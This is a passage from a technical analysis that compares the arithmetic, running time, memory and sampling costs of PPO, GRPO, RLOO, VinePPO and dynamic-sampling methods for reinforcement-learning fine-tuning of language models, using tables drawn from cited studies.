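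Published estimates differ in which stages they include. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives 8M for GRPO and 14M for PPO, counting only one forward pass by the policy. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives 10M for GRPO, or 8M without a reference model. *sGPO* (2026) also gets 10M by adding up the stages but uses 12M, apparently to allow for software overhead. The highest GRPO total is 1.5 times the lowest, but the ratio of PPO to GRPO in *Neural Thickets* is 1.75, close to the 1.67 in the table.

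This estimate assumes that every parameter is active for every token, which isn't true of mixture-of-experts models. It leaves out the prompt and the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. It also counts computation per token, so the five-to-three ratio of completions holds only if both methods produce completions of similar length.

Other choices change the ratio more:

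| Set-up | Critic-free | PPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic account | 12M | 20M | 1.67 |
| No reference model | 10M | 18M | 1.80 |
| Reward model as large as the policy | 14M | 22M | 1.57 |
| Two training passes over each batch | 18M | 32M | 1.78 |
| Four training passes over each batch | 30M | 56M | 1.87 |
| Critic a quarter of the policy's size | 12M | 14M | 1.17 |

Using a reward model lowers the ratio of PPO's compute to that of RLOO or GRPO, because all three methods have to run it. Extra training passes push the ratio towards 2, since PPO trains two networks in each pass instead of one. With a small critic, runs that generate the same number of completions use nearly the same amount of compute.

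In Kazemnejad and colleagues' matched runs, which made two training passes over each batch, PPO used about 1.78 times as much arithmetic as RLOO or GRPO. With as much arithmetic as PPO used, RLOO and GRPO could have drawn 14 completions per prompt instead of 8.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, RLOO at k = 4 used more than twice as much computation as PPO, if PPO drew one completion per prompt. RLOO at k = 2 used about 1.1 to 1.3 times as much, assuming that the policy, critic and reward model were all the same size and the answers equally long. The lower figure applies if RLOO skipped the old-policy pass, which it doesn't need because it doesn't clip. RLOO at k = 2 still beat PPO in all three settings, and because PPO's critic adds computation, that comparison is fairer than the number of completions suggests.

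### Why running time differs from arithmetic

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed each stage of PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, using eight A100 GPUs and drawing eight completions of up to 5,120 tokens for each of 128 prompts. There was no reference model, so the arithmetic comes to 18M per token.

| Stage | Arithmetic | Median seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2M | 181 |
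| Old-policy probabilities | 2M | 43 |
| Critic's predictions | 2M | 38 |
| Training the policy | 6M | 160 |
| Training the critic | 6M | 151 |
| Whole step, including overhead | 18M | 582 |

Generation accounts for 11% of the arithmetic but took 31% of the time. It took over four times as long as the old-policy pass, which needs the same number of operations. The critic's two stages took 189 seconds, so a critic-free step on the same completions would have taken about 393 seconds. PPO therefore took about 1.5 times as long per completion, less than the 1.8 times that the operation counts would suggest.

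Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results for the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic, rather than arithmetic, as the main limit on generation speed. In training, the whole completion already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that GRPO avoids the critic's work and memory but still has to generate tokens in sequence, as PPO does.

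Generation usually takes a larger share of the time than it did in Li and colleagues' runs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and 58% when outputs were lengthened to imitate long reasoning. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62%, for a 14-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens. In *RollPacker* (2025), generation took 71% of the time, judging 7% and training 22% on a task in which a language model judged the answers.

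A critic adds proportionally less to the running time when generation takes up a larger share of it. Li and colleagues' critic took 189 seconds, almost as long as the 203 seconds for the policy's passes outside generation. In the *RollPacker* example, a critic that took the same time relative to those passes would lengthen the step by only about a fifth.

### Waiting for the longest completion

In most systems, training can't start until every completion in the batch is finished. *ARC* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) describes a production run in which the median completion had 13,400 tokens, a tenth had more than 69,400, and 1.3% reached the limit of 100,000. *Seer* (2025) reports that nearly half of the generation time can pass with only the longest completions still running.

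This means generation time can grow more slowly than the number of completions. With the lengths in the *ARC* example, a batch of 512 would contain about seven completions at the limit, and a batch of 2,048 about 27. Either batch would take at least as long as generating 100,000 tokens one after another. If the GPUs have memory to spare, the larger batch can take much less than four times as long. But when Chen and colleagues doubled GRPO's group size, training took about twice as long.

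Single-sample methods can avoid some of the waiting. Xu and Ding simulated a task with very uneven completion times, starting 48 completions and training on 24. Collecting three complete groups of eight took 486 seconds, while taking the first 24 completions to finish took 112. But the faster method discards the slowest half. Hard problems often need long answers, and Zhang, Wo and colleagues warn that keeping whatever finishes first favours short ones.

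Sampling in groups also reduces computation, because the model processes each prompt only once during generation for all its completions. Suppose prompts have 1,000 tokens and answers have 100. At k = 1, generation processes 1,100 tokens per completion. At k = 4, it processes 350 per completion, since four completions share one pass over the prompt. If the other stages still process the whole prompt for every completion, the total arithmetic of a critic-free method falls by about 11%.

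### Memory, and VinePPO's exchange of memory for time

Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model's value network at 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. Lambert's figure of 14 GB covers only the weights, at two bytes each. The rest of the 112 GB holds gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Training without a value network frees this memory, which can speed up generation by letting more completions run at once.

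VinePPO, the most accurate method in that study, needs no value network, but its extra completions made each step slower than PPO's on the same hardware. It made up for this by needing fewer steps to match PPO's peak accuracy:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per step | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per step | 380 | 583 |
| Slowdown per step | 4.8 times | 1.9 times |
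| Reduction in steps to reach PPO's peak | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reported reduction in time to reach PPO's peak | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 divided by 1.9 is about 1.5, but those for the smaller model are not. With nine times fewer steps, each taking 4.8 times as long, VinePPO would finish 1.9 times as fast, not 3.0. Step times may have varied during training, but the averages support a speedup closer to twofold.

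The equal episode counts leave out these extra completions. For a solution with ten steps of equal length, the 90 continuations together contain about as much text as 50 full solutions. VinePPO never trains on the continuations, so their compute is only 2M per token. With two training passes over each batch, VinePPO's total compute is about 118M per token of the original solution, compared with 32M for PPO.

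The comparison between VinePPO and PPO therefore depends on the unit of measurement. VinePPO generates about 50 times as much text for each training completion, uses 3.7 times as much arithmetic and takes 2 to 5 times as long. Yet it reached PPO's peak sooner, so a generation-matched comparison that counted every continuation would have made an efficient method look wasteful. Kazemnejad and colleagues give no step times for RLOO or GRPO, so their results don't show how those methods compare with PPO at equal time.

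### Completions that never reach training

Dynamic sampling, as *DAPO* calls replacing groups whose completions all get the same reward, makes the number of completions per step vary. Xu and Ding point out that papers using this method usually report learning steps, and that the number of sampling rounds can be several times the number of learning steps, for example five times.

They also present their formula, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, as the number of completions dynamic sampling needs for a prompt with success rate p, which is about 10 when p = 0.1. But the formula counts one completion plus the average number of further draws needed to get the opposite result, so it describes drawing completions one at a time and stopping once there is both a success and a failure. *DAPO* draws 16 at once. At p = 0.1, about 81% of these groups contain both results, so the method generates roughly 20 completions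 for every 16 it keeps. At p = 0.01, only 15% do, and it generates about 108 for every 16 it keeps.

In the production run that Zhang, Wo and colleagues examined, the share of usable groups, meaning those with mixed rewards, fell from 53% to 27% over 88 steps. The system therefore had to generate 1.9 completions for each one in a usable group at the start and 3.7 at the end. The total compute was higher than this because the system starts more groups than it is likely to need. If too many are usable, it drops some at random after generating and scoring them in full.

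Discarded completions are cheaper than the ones used for training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) handles this by charging 2M for every sampled token and 6M for every trained one, and by adding any sampling done before training. Applying the same idea to the basic account, with no passes over discarded text except generation, gives:

| Share of groups kept | Discarded completions per kept one | Cost per kept token |
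|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 12M |
| 53% | 0.9 | 13.8M |
| 27% | 2.7 | 17.4M |
| 20% | 4 | 20M |

A critic-free method with dynamic sampling therefore loses its whole advantage in arithmetic over PPO when it keeps only one group in five.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling doesn't necessarily slow training down, because the longest completions determine the generation time. In its experiments, training also reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. But generating groups that are later discarded can take a lot of time when few groups are usable. The scheduler in *ARC*, which stops unpromising groups early and replaces them, cut generation time by 37%. Only a small part of that reduction came from running completions in a better order.

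PPO also has hidden completions, which it uses to pretrain the critic. If the 50 pretraining steps in *VAPO* used full batches, they added 16% to the number of completions but only about 6% to the arithmetic. A completion that trains only the critic takes 2M per token to generate and 8M per token for the critic's passes, which is at most half of PPO's usual 20M.

Pretraining the critic can take far more compute than that. Li and colleagues took a critic from an earlier PPO run, froze it and used it as both the baseline and the reward for a new run. Freezing it reduced the compute for a 300-step run from 388 GPU-hours to 281. But the earlier run had taken 901 GPU-hours and about 560,000 completions with checked answers. Saving 107 GPU-hours per run, it would take nine runs to make up for those 901 GPU-hours. This somewhat overstates the compute needed for the critic, because the earlier run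 also produced the policy that the new runs started from.

SPO looks better under the same accounting. It generates at most as many initial completions as 68 training steps do, but it doesn't train on them, so they take only about as much arithmetic as 11 steps.

### The 512-prompt example at equal compute

With a critic as large as the policy, the basic account gives RLOO 512,000 completions for the arithmetic that single-sample PPO spends on 307,200 in the earlier example:

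| Run | Prompts × k | Steps | Completions | Arithmetic relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, single-sample | 512 × 1 | 600 | 307,200 | 1.0 |
| PPO, multi-sample | 128 × 4 | 600 | 307,200 | 1.0 |
| RLOO, same prompts | 512 × 4 | 600 | 1,228,800 | 2.4 |
| RLOO, same completions | 128 × 4 | 600 | 307,200 | 0.6 |
| RLOO, same arithmetic, fewer prompts per step | 213 × 4 | 600 | 511,200 | 1.0 |
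| RLOO, same arithmetic, fewer steps | 512 × 4 | 250 | 512,000 | 1.0 |

The prompt-matched run gives RLOO 2.4 times PPO's compute, and the generation-matched run gives it 60%. A compute-matched run falls between them, at 213 prompts per step. Matching running time instead of compute brings the number of prompts closer to that of the generation-matched run. If PPO takes 1.5 times as long per completion, as in Li and colleagues' measurements, RLOO gets about 190 prompts per step. If generation dominates and the critic adds a fifth to the running time, RLOO gets about 154.

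These differences are large enough to change what the variance formulas predict. With a ratio of 9 between the variance within prompts and the variance between them, RLOO at k = 4 had a gradient variance of 16/N, compared with 10/N for single-sample PPO with a perfect critic. If RLOO generates two-thirds more completions, its variance falls to 9.6/N, slightly below PPO's. If the two runs instead take equal time, with PPO 1.5 times as slow, RLOO's variance is about 10.8/N, slightly above PPO's. In this example, RLOO roughly makes up for its noisier baseline and repeated prompts by using the compute that PPO needs for its critic to generate more completions.

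Dynamic sampling would remove much of that gain. If RLOO kept only 27% of its groups, then by the same arithmetic it could train on about 353,000 completions instead of 512,000. It would have to generate 1.3 million to get them, more than four times as many as PPO.
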